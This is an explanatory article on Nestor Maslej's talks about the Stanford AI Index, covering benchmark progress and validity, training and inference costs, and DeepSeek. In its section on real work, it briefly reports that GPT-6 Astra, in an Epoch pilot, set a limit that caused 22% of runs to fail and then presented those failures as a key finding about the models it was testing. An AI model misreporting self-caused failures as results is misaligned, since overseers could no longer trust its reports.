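# Nestor Maslej's talks and interviews on the Stanford AI Index

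## Maslej, the AI Index and the record of public appearances

Nestor Maslej is a Canadian researcher who edited the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on artificial intelligence. The Index collects figures on AI research, technical performance, economics, policy and public opinion. Governments, companies and journalists use it as a reference, and during those three years Maslej was one of the people who explained it to them on radio, on podcasts and at conferences. He summarized the Index's data and also gave forecasts and opinions, which the data can make more or less plausible but cannot prove or disprove.

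### The Index and its data

The AI Index began in 2017 as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that publishes an assessment of the field every few years, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). HAI, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, houses the Index. A steering committee of academics and people from industry leads the Index, and a small staff assembles the report.

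The 2023 edition of the AI Index ran to 302 pages, nearly 60% more than the year before. IEEE Spectrum attributed the growth largely to the boom in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and to a bigger effort to gather data on ethics. The 2025 edition had 456 pages in eight chapters, covering topics from research and development to public opinion.

Much of the Index's data comes from other organisations. In Stanford HAI's *Inside The New AI Index* (2024), Maslej named LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey and the International Federation of Robotics among the partners. The staff also produce their own data. Ray Perrault, who co-directs the steering committee, told IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that the team was doing more of this but was limited by funding. By 2025 this original work included estimates of the cost of running a finished model. *How much does it cost to train frontier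 AI models?*, a related paper by Cottier, Rahman, Maslej and two others, extended the 2024 Index's estimates of training costs to as many as 45 models. It calculated the cost in three ways: from hardware and energy, from cloud rental prices, and from spending on research staff.

HAI describes the Index as independent, fairly in terms of who controls the report, but the Index has close ties to the industry. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee that includes Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google and Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs, though Manyika and Shoham also hold university posts. The figures on how many companies use AI come from McKinsey, which sells advice on using AI. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to check who collected each one.

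Coverage is also uneven between countries. In *Measuring and Visualizing AI*, a January 2025 episode of the podcast Policy Prompt, a host asked about closed systems such as Russia and North Korea, and Maslej acknowledged that there is less data on them than on the United States. The Index's counts of AI models by country rely on media and academic reports, so a team reading mostly Western sources could miss some models. He thought the counts of published research were more representative.

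### Maslej's part in it

Maslej came to AI from the social sciences. He earned a degree in social studies at Harvard in 2017 and a master's in comparative government at Oxford in 2021, and worked as an analyst at several Toronto startups before joining HAI, according to his Rise of AI conference biography, *Nestor Maslej*. On Policy Prompt, he described his undergraduate thesis on economic development in Eastern Europe and said that unease about his own social media use had led him to study new technologies. He applied for the Stanford job about a year before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

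This background affects how much weight his technical remarks can bear. Maslej is a well-placed reader of AI research but does not build AI systems. He acknowledged this on the same podcast, saying that there is probably a better way to build AI than the current one and that he would not be the person to find it.

Maslej contributed to the 2022 edition of the Index, then served as research manager and editor-in-chief for the next three. He also managed the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive comparison of national AI activity. Stanford HAI's methodological paper for the tool describes 36 countries and 42 indicators in eight groups, or "pillars". Users can set the weights themselves, for example by counting research more than infrastructure. A country's rank therefore depends partly on what the user considers important.

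Outside Stanford, Maslej was a fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. He briefed US policymakers and testified before the Canadian and Italian parliaments. The OECD's profile page, *Nestor Maslej*, also lists him in an expert group on an AI index for the organisation.

The 2026 report has a new lead and editor-in-chief, Sha Sajadieh, and lists Loredana Fattorini as research manager. Maslej, still at Stanford, is listed as an affiliated researcher. He is the eighth listed author and is credited as a contributor to five of the nine chapters: research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, and policy. Stanford HAI published the Index's November 2026 update under Sajadieh's byline. Undated biographies on conference and OECD pages still give Maslej's older title of research manager, so they are unreliable sources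 for his current job.

### What Maslej said the Index is for

On Policy Prompt, Maslej gave his fullest account of the Index's purpose. When the project started, he said, there were "a lot of narratives about the tech" and few numbers to test them against. People could say that AI was improving quickly or that businesses were adopting it, but they had no baseline for judging how quickly or how many. The Index was meant to supply one for business leaders, legislators and the general public.

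He thought the need was as great as ever in 2025. His example was from that week, when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a steep fall in technology shares, which then partly recovered. Maslej had read DeepSeek's paper the week before and found it impressive, but it had not occurred to him that it would cause a sell-off. He thought the market was reacting to a story.

Maslej also described how policymakers became more interested after ChatGPT's release. Before it, he had written to offer them briefings, and they would answer that "we have other things to worry about". Afterwards the same people wrote back to ask whether he still had time. This is one person's recollection, and retelling may have exaggerated it. But it is consistent with the Index's own count of AI mentions in legislative proceedings around the world, which nearly doubled in 2023 to 2,175.

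According to Maslej, business leaders were by then asking him whether AI would slump after a burst of hype, as cryptocurrency had. Policymakers had mostly accepted that the technology mattered and wanted to know how to make it safe and reliable.

Maslej also went beyond the data in these conversations and gave his own opinions, which are informed by his work as editor of the Index but are not its findings. On the same podcast, he said he would bet on AI being ubiquitous in five or ten years, but had no idea whose AI it would be. He also warned that people are bad at predicting the future and should revise their guesses as events unfold, which applies to his own guesses too.

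### The interviews and talks

Three interviews carry most of the evidence for Maslej's views, and they differ in how close the printed text is to what he said.

Policy Prompt published a full transcript, which makes it the best source for Maslej's wording, but the transcript has errors, such as "grade-A" mathematics where he almost certainly said "grade eight". The interview was also friendly. Maslej was a fellow at CIGI, which produces the podcast, and the hosts seldom pressed him.

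Marketplace's *AI is surpassing humans in several areas, Stanford report says* (2024) is an edited transcript of a US radio interview. It is much shorter, with four answers from Maslej, nearly all about how fast AI systems were improving and how to test them.

The third is a conversation with Ben Lorica, host of the podcast The Data Exchange, who released the audio as the episode *2025 Artificial Intelligence Index*. The written version, Gradient Flow's *An In-Depth Look at the Stanford AI Index Report*, covers more topics than the other two, including prices, China, company surveys and training data. Lorica calls it a "heavily edited excerpt". On Policy Prompt, Maslej said "I think" or "kind of" in most sentences, but almost none of these hedges remain in the Gradient Flow text. The text is therefore decent evidence of which claims Maslej made, but weak evidence of how confident he was in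 them.

Maslej also discussed the 2023 edition in *The Progress of AI*, an episode of the podcast Last Week on Earth with GARI, where he had talked about the 2022 report a year earlier. He discussed the 2024 edition on Practical AI, according to *Nestor Maslej*, his guest page on the podcast network Changelog. He appeared twice on @HPCpodcast, a programme about high-performance computing, and insideHPC's *The Annual Stanford AI Index Reveals a Fast-Changing Industry* (2025) announced the second appearance. The journal Nature's news coverage of the 2024 edition also included comments from him.

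| Date | Outlet | Form | Edition discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Last Week on Earth with GARI | Podcast | 2023 |
| April 2024 | Nature | Comments in a news article | 2024 |
| 15 April 2024 | Stanford HAI | Article by Maslej | 2024 |
| 2 May 2024 | Marketplace | Radio interview, edited transcript | 2024 |
| 7 June 2024 | @HPCpodcast (insideHPC) | Podcast | 2024 |
| 2 July 2024 | Practical AI (Changelog) | Podcast | 2024 |
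| 31 January 2025 (recording) | Policy Prompt | Podcast, full transcript | 2024, with a preview of 2025 |
| Spring 2025 | The Data Exchange (Gradient Flow) | Podcast, heavily edited written excerpt | 2025 |
| August 2025 | @HPCpodcast (insideHPC) | Podcast | 2025 |

The dates matter because each edition mainly covers the previous year. When Maslej told Marketplace in May 2024 where AI still trailed humans, he was relying on figures from 2023. The Policy Prompt recording was made between editions, and he was already using data that HAI would publish that spring.

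Conference talks are less well documented. HAI held an event called *Presenting the 2024 AI Index*. Maslej also has a speaker page for the Rise of AI conference, and AI Accelerator Institute's *Nestor Maslej* is his speaker page for LLMOps Silicon Valley, a meeting about running language models in commercial products. Both pages give his biography but not his remarks.

### Who else speaks for the Index

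Press coverage often attributes statements to "the Stanford AI Index" that were made by a particular person, frequently someone other than Maslej. IEEE Spectrum's 2023 article on the report, published while Maslej was editor, quotes only Perrault. The magazine's 2025 article quotes Yolanda Gil, who chairs the steering committee with Perrault. Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, presented that year's findings at a Fortune conference in Singapore in July 2025.

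Wald and Maslej differed significantly in how they compared AI with humans. Fortune (2025) reported that Wald told the audience "there are very few task categories where human ability surpasses AI". Six months earlier, Maslej had told Policy Prompt that there was still "a lot of intelligence that is really only human", such as cracking an egg or putting up a building. The two statements are compatible if Wald meant the task categories that researchers test and Maslej meant everything they don't test. Still, a reader who took Wald's statement as the editor's view would seriously misunderstand Maslej's position.

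Even an article with Maslej's byline may not give his own views. On 15 April 2024 HAI published two articles about the new edition. Shana Lynch wrote Stanford HAI's *AI Index* (2024), a summary in charts, and Maslej wrote the other. His article opens with nearly the same sentences as the co-directors' message at the front of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), about how a decade earlier the best systems could not classify images as well as people could. Its only quotation is from a colleague, Vanessa Parli. The article is best read as the institute's announcement under Maslej's name, and the interviews are much better evidence of his own views.

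### Terms that recur in the interviews

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Maslej traced the practice to the time when researchers didn't know whether a program could tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li created ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that gave researchers a common way to test this.

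Two tests come up repeatedly. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. DailyAI gives the human baseline as 89.8%. On the Chatbot Arena website, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and pick the reply they prefer. A public leaderboard ranks the models by these votes rather than by scores against an answer key. Maslej called this a more "democratic" form of evaluation.

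He also distinguished models by how their developers release them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learns during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service. Journalists and some HAI articles often call open-weight models "open source", although a developer can publish the weights and still withhold the training data and code. According to Maslej, supporters of open weights argue that openness helps transparency and innovation, while supporters of closed models argue that the technology is too dangerous to hand to everyone.

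## The pace of progress and what benchmarks measure

Maslej said that AI models were improving very quickly on benchmarks, but that the tests missed much of what people do at work. If a test has little to do with practical work, a rising score on it is poor evidence that AI is becoming more useful. Results from 2026 suggest that the gains do carry over to real work, but that they arrive later and are smaller.

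### Forecasts and short-lived tests

In May 2024 Maslej told Marketplace that AI still trailed people at competition-level mathematics and at visual common sense, the ability to draw everyday conclusions from an image. He said it was "really not a question of if" AI would pass the human level, but of when. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off, although he said it was "definitely an open question" how much room for improvement remained.

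The mathematics forecast soon came true. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI put the best systems 7.9 percentage points ahead of people on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecast was a fairly safe one, since the gap had been only 0.3 points a year earlier. Visual common sense is harder to check, because the 2026 edition's technical chapter has no section on the test the Index had used. People were still well ahead on a related skill, reading analog clocks. The best model read them correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

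Maslej was right about the plateau and, if anything, too cautious. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two. The group dates the acceleration to April 2024, the month before the Marketplace interview.

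In Nature's article on the 2024 edition, Maslej said that researchers could once use a benchmark for five to ten years, but that with progress this fast, many tests now lose their value much sooner. The usual cause is saturation, which means the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish them.

The 2025 edition reports large gains on three benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the best system solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Over the same year, scores rose by 48.9 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 18.8 points on MMMU, which combines text and images.

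The 2026 edition reports a rise from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with human-checked problems. These figures appear to come from a chart in which 100% means the human level, not a perfect score. The same edition's timeline lists raw scores of about 76% and 77% for two leading models from late 2025. Reading the reported rise as a continuation of the earlier edition's SWE-bench series would make the test seem closer to saturation than it was.

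In spring 2025 Maslej told Lorica that FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a new test in the ARC series of puzzles were still hard for AI. The best systems at the time solved 2% of FrontierMath and scored 8.8% on Humanity's Last Exam. Within a year the top score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen by 30 points. In its 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's fourth and hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC series.

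By May 2026, Epoch AI considered the standard recipe for such tests obsolete (*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, 2026). That recipe was text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer in a few hours. Tests of this kind have stayed useful for less time than the few years Maslej estimated.

### What the tests leave out

On Policy Prompt, Maslej thought academic tests were bad at capturing the skills businesses need, such as persuading, negotiating, writing a good email and knowing when to send it. He described developers announcing that a new model beats the previous best by 2% on a test of school mathematics and implying that businesses should therefore use it, though few businesses do school mathematics. He also gave putting up a building as an example of something AI could not do, drawing on jokes that construction companies put on their scaffolding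 about ChatGPT finishing the job. He said people tend to think of lawyers and doctors as intelligent workers and forget builders.

The two kinds of work in Maslej's argument have since developed differently. Negotiation and email mostly involve language, so researchers could in principle test them on a computer. Construction is physical work, and there his point has held up well. According to the 2026 edition, robots have a 12% success rate on real household tasks, compared with 89.4% on a benchmark of simulated ones.

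Maslej had already asked for broader tests in the Marketplace interview. He wanted to know how well AI could "think flexibly", but admitted he found it hard to imagine what such a benchmark would look like.

### Melanie Mitchell's objections

Nature covered the 2024 edition under a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. Two weeks later the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), argued that the evidence did not support this claim. A model that outscores people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name is not necessarily better than people at reading comprehension.

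Mitchell gave four reasons why a high score can mislead. One is contamination, meaning that the test's questions and answers may have been in the model's training data. Outsiders often can't check this because companies such as OpenAI keep that data secret. Another is that, even if the exact questions were absent, the model may have seen many similar ones and may be reusing their patterns instead of reasoning.

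A model may also have found a shortcut. One system that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs was relying partly on rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant tumours. Finally, the test may lack validity, meaning that a good score does not predict real-world performance as it would for a person. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) uses the example of the bar exam, where a pass is decent evidence that someone will make a competent lawyer, but only because the exam was designed for humans.

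Maslej largely accepted the objection about validity in later remarks. Besides making the Policy Prompt argument, he told Lorica that academic benchmarks and practical use were diverging. He didn't raise contamination in any of the three long interviews, but the 2025 edition, which he edited, cites a study by the company Scale that found significant contamination in many models' results on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The edition also cites a review of 24 prominent benchmarks, 14 of which did not report statistical significance.

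The other two objections went mostly unanswered. On Policy Prompt, Maslej came closest to addressing the one about similar training items when he said that AI systems see billions of times more text than a person does and still make mistakes in logic that a ten-year-old wouldn't. But he was making a point about the efficiency of the human brain, not questioning the test scores. He did not discuss shortcuts, which are also absent from the 2025 edition's section on benchmarking.

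In the same interview he said that the best systems could probably beat "most humans, if not all humans" at competition mathematics or advanced reading comprehension. Mitchell had warned against inferring a general ability from the name of a test in this way. Maslej thought the tests covered too few abilities, while Mitchell had the more basic concern that a test may fail to measure even the ability it is named after. Adding more kinds of tests would widen the coverage but would not help with Mitchell's concern, which is why Mitchell called for tests that vary their questions and control for shortcuts.

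Later work on benchmark quality supports Mitchell, though one widely quoted number may overstate the problem. The 2026 edition cites a review that found invalid questions on nine benchmarks, with rates of up to 42% on GSM8K. But the Index's chart labels the measure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that were faulty. If it means that here, the error rate for the whole test could be far below 42%.

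Researchers have also made some progress on validity. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method, published in *Nature*, that builds an "ability profile" for each model and uses it to predict results on unfamiliar tasks. A buyer would learn more from good predictions of this kind than from a score on one test.

Recent results in mathematics show that models do more than memorise, since no model can have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-open problems, and in September 2026 the company published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Contamination may still have inflated the older test scores, but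 the mathematical ability was real and went well beyond the competition mathematics that Maslej had discussed in 2024.

### Short tasks and long ones

Maslej told Lorica that AI did better than people on simple tasks with little time, while people did better on complex tasks that took hours. He mentioned a study of computer science research without naming it, but his description matches RE-Bench, which the 2025 edition covers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built RE-Bench from seven open-ended engineering tasks in machine-learning research. AI agents and human experts work on the same tasks with the same time budget, and the benchmark scores the quality of their solutions.

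With two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts, but they gained less from extra time, and the experts scored twice as high as the AI with a total of 32 hours over several attempts. Agents already matched experts at some narrower jobs, such as writing Triton kernels, small programs that make graphics chips run efficiently.

METR's other well-known measure is based on how long tasks take human experts. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* reported that, in early results, models nearly always completed tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded only about 10% of the time on tasks that take more than four hours. The task length that models could handle at 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months for six years.

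By late 2025 that length had reached nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, according to a passage from Anthropic that Ftrain quotes. At the old rate, it would reach about 16 hours a year later. Epoch AI found that progress in METR's series sped up by 40% from October 2024, which implies a doubling time of about five months and a figure closer to 26 hours. Both figures are extrapolations, and direct measurement has become difficult. Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* reported that METR could not reliably measure Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, because it had run out of sufficiently long tasks. METR has also written that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure.

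The boundary Maslej described was moving quickly, so "several hours" is now a poor guide to it. The METR figures also have limits, since a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs and, as Anthropic noted, the test is idealised, with no people to consult and no real-world consequences.

### What drives the gains

Maslej attributed the fast progress mainly to scaling, which means building larger models and training them on more data. He told Marketplace about a "significant paper" from 2020 which showed that language models improve at many tasks when developers do this. It was probably *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. On Policy Prompt, Maslej said that there had been minor improvements in design, but that "it's really a story of scaling".

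Maslej warned that the pace of progress might not continue, and compared AI to commercial aviation. Airliners got faster through the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, and people were so excited that they reserved seats on future flights to the Moon. But airliner speeds have been flat since the 1970s. AI progress has not flattened yet, but airliners improved for about three decades before they stopped, so two more years of rapid gains in AI do little to refute the comparison.

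A shortage of training data was one possible limit on progress. Researchers expected, with 80% confidence, that developers would exhaust the supply of good, accessible data between 2026 and 2032, so it mattered whether synthetic data, meaning the output of other AI models, could make up the shortfall. In 2024 Maslej told Marketplace that models trained on synthetic data performed worse. A year later he told Lorica that adding synthetic data to real data did little for general language models and that replacing real data did noticeable harm, but that synthetic data worked remarkably well in health and science.

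The first year of that window is nearly over, and pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, still seems to be improving. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has kept falling for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The loss curves don't show how much of the training text was synthetic, however, so they can't be used to judge whether Maslej was right to doubt synthetic text.

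Kaplan's post is harder to reconcile with the idea that progress comes mainly from scaling. According to Kaplan, the recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high.

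A Japanese summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of the evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it should have been stronger if only pretraining mattered, but it scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

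The Index had already recorded part of this change while Maslej was editor. The 2025 edition reported that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. That is more than a marginal improvement. Maslej himself said on Policy Prompt that algorithms were becoming more efficient. His account of scaling fits the years up to 2023 better than the years since.

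Scale still matters. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of it. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures for its own training runs.

### Real work in 2026

In 2025 Maslej had few good measurements of how AI performs at ordinary jobs. Researchers have since produced several. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out and on 15.8% with the later model Claude Fable 5. Part of the gain came from better software around the model.

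Even the tasks in these tests are tidier than real work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of the tests, including the Remote Labor Index, in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expected higher scores to come with more practical value, but did not expect them to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

Epoch AI tried to get closer by testing models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first full round. Graders scored each task against the same requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

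Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if a person had submitted them, so the result doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing the staff. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In general, the models were better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that needed judgment.

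The average also leaves out some progress. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. If a work test drops the tasks AI has mastered, its results will keep showing failure as long as harder tasks remain.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. This is good evidence for Maslej's complaint, since anyone choosing between them by index score would have missed a large difference in the quality of their work.

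This evidence comes from one small research organisation, though, and another test of professional work produced a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. Which model is better therefore depends on the work, which fits the advice Maslej gave businesses in 2025, according to Gradient Flow, to test models on their own tasks and not rely on leaderboards alone.

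## Costs and competition between developers and countries

In April 2024 Stanford HAI published an article by Maslej with a section headed "AI Gets More Expensive". A year later, Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) included a section by him headed "Models Become Cheaper to Use". Both headings were accurate, because the first referred to training cost, which is what a developer pays to build a model, and the second to inference cost, which is the expense of running the finished model. Inference cost is usually given in dollars per million tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one.

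On Policy Prompt, Maslej said that the leading developers were in "a bit of an arms race" that pushed their costs up, while mid-tier models were getting much cheaper to train and run. A company like Google, he argued, could not afford to lose even 5% or 10% of its advertising revenue to a rival's chatbot, so it had good reason to keep paying for more powerful models.

The contrast is therefore mostly between the best models and merely good ones. The best models also became more expensive to use. In February 2025 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, one of the leading models of the time. According to Stanford HAI, o1 was nearly six times as expensive as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

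### Training costs

The 2024 article put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Researchers at Epoch AI led the work on these estimates. According to Stanford HAI, they worked out which chips a developer had used, how many and for how long, and then multiplied the hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider, normally at the discounted rate for a three-year commitment. Of the 138 large models that qualified for the analysis, only 48 had enough public information for an estimate.

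This method covers computing but leaves out salaries and failed experiments. A company that bought its chips may also have paid more or less than the rental price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indicated that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so either the estimate is low or his figure included other expenses.

The 2024 edition puts GPT-4's cost at $78,352,034, but the estimates are much rougher than that. The estimate for the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design underlies nearly all later language models, fell from $930 in the 2024 edition to $670 in the next. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each rose by about $1 million.

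The estimates are good evidence that costs rose steeply up to 2023, but few cover later models. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million and xAI's Grok-2 at $107 million. Costs probably had not peaked, although both figures are below the one for Gemini Ultra. The companies with the most expensive models had probably stopped publishing the details needed to estimate their costs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2024 that training runs costing around $1 billion were already under way.

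The 2026 edition's chapter on research and development has no section on training costs. Stanford HAI reports in the chapter that the computing power used for training kept rising, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their leading models or how long they trained them. Kaplan said that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power behind Anthropic's models, which is a reason to be careful with any recent figure.

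### The 280-fold fall in prices

The best-known number from Maslej's last edition measures how far the price of inference fell. In November 2022, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens and scored 64.8% on MMLU. By October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B reached that score for $0.07 per million tokens. This is a 286-fold fall, which Maslej and the Index rounded to "more than 280".

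The length of time is wrong. Gradient Flow has Maslej saying that the fall took about a year and a half, and the same slip appears in the report itself and in his April 2025 article. From November 2022 to October 2024 is 23 months. The difference matters to anyone who wants a yearly rate:

- Over 18 months, the rate would be 286^(12/18), or about 43-fold a year.
- Over 23 months, it is 286^(12/23), or about 19-fold a year.

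A 19-fold yearly fall is still extraordinary, but it is less than half of what the published timespan implies.

Prices also fall at different rates for different tasks. The cheapest model scoring above 50% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost $15 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 that December, a 125-fold fall in seven months. At that pace, the price would fall about 3,900-fold in a year, far above the range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year that Epoch AI estimated across tasks. A short period that happens to start with an expensive new model and end with a cheap one is a poor guide to the long-run trend.

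These figures are prices, although the Index calls them costs. Each is an average of what the seller charges for input and output, with input counting three times as much. A seller can cut prices by accepting a smaller profit or even a loss, and there were many more sellers by late 2024 than in 2022. Some of the fall may therefore reflect competition rather than cheaper computing.

Much of it was surely real, though, because the models had become far smaller. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Two years later Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini passed 60% with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. A model with fewer parameters generally needs less computation for each token, so it is faster and cheaper to run.

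Developers can get a good small model by training it for longer than would otherwise be worthwhile. They pay more once, for the training, and save on every later query. Part of the fall in inference costs therefore came from extra spending on training.

A score of 60% on MMLU was not a high score by 2024, and a small model that matches a large one on a single test may do worse on others. The same caution applies to the 2026 edition's description of OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, as comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion. The edition names AIME, a mathematics competition, as one of these benchmarks, but its chart shows OLMo 3 scoring 78.1% on it and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%.

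The 2026 edition's research chapter doesn't continue the price series, but it does estimate how much energy a medium-length prompt uses. For the best models, that estimate rose from about 7 watt-hours with GPT-4 to about 22 with GPT-5 on its high setting.

### The Jevons paradox

Vass Bednar, a host of Policy Prompt, asked Maslej whether future editions would reflect the Jevons paradox. The idea comes from coal use in the nineteenth century. Better engines needed less coal for the same work, which made coal power cheaper, so people used it for more things and burned more coal in total.

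Maslej said that AI had become cheaper, easier to use and more effective, and that lower costs were very likely to spread it further. He added that businesses still hadn't worked out how to use it reliably.

This is a weaker claim than the paradox. If AI needs a tenth of the computing for each task, its total use of computing rises only if people give it more than ten times as many tasks. AI could gain many new users without reaching that point. When the other host, Paul Samson, asked about energy, Maslej was less definite and said the answer depended on whether developers kept building larger models.

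So far the totals have risen, as the paradox predicts. According to the 2026 edition, the leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, but the power capacity of AI data centres rose from 13.5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 29.6 a year later, close to New York State's peak demand. This doesn't prove that lower prices caused the growth, because some of the capacity is used to train new models and companies also build for demand that may not come.

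### DeepSeek and Grok-2

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons before answering, in January 2025. It reported that V3 cost about $6 million. The hosts of Policy Prompt played a news clip that compared this with the hundreds of millions of dollars that Google and OpenAI had spent.

Maslej called DeepSeek's success "a continuation of a lot of trends". Algorithms had been getting more efficient for some time, and the big American companies' lead had already seemed small to him in August 2024, when xAI released Grok-2. Elon Musk had founded xAI only in March 2023, but Maslej thought Grok-2 scored nearly as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the Chatbot Arena scores for February 2025, xAI's best model scored 1,288, about the same as Anthropic's 1,284 but well below OpenAI's 1,366.

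Grok-2, which cost an estimated $107 million to train, showed that a newcomer with a lot of money could catch up quickly. DeepSeek's result was alarming because it suggested that a newcomer might not need that much money. Maslej named two developers, Inflection and Germany's Aleph Alpha, that had dropped out of the race because they couldn't keep up. Even if the leaders' technical advantage was small, competing with them could still be very expensive.

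Critics argued that DeepSeek's real costs were much higher than $6 million once salaries, equipment and research were included, and one press report that the Index links to put its hardware spending at up to $500 million. Both sides can be right, because DeepSeek had counted only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips. The Index estimated $79 million for GPT-4 in a similar way, so those two numbers are roughly comparable. Comparing the $6 million with everything that OpenAI or Google spent on research and equipment is misleading.

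Whether DeepSeek continued a trend depends on which model one compares it with. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* connects DeepSeek's methods to a pattern in which models become three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate, a model like GPT-4 would have cost about $12 million by December 2024. DeepSeek's $6 million for a better model is ahead of the trend, but not far ahead. However, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before DeepSeek's V3, at an estimated cost of $170 million, and the trend would have lowered that only to about $108 million. Maslej was right that costs were falling, but DeepSeek was much further ahead of Meta than gradual progress would explain.

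DeepSeek's prices are low, but its V3.2 model used the most energy per prompt, about 23 watt-hours, in the 2026 edition's estimates for models released in 2025.

### What a 1.70% gap means

The 2025 edition reported that the top American model's lead over the top Chinese model on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. Over the same period, the top closed model's lead over the top open-weight model fell from 8.04% to 1.70%.

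The Arena gap between the best American and Chinese models was identical to the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, because both of these main findings in the edition compared the same two models. Google's best model, which was American and closed, had 1,385 points, and DeepSeek's, which was Chinese and open-weight, had 1,362.

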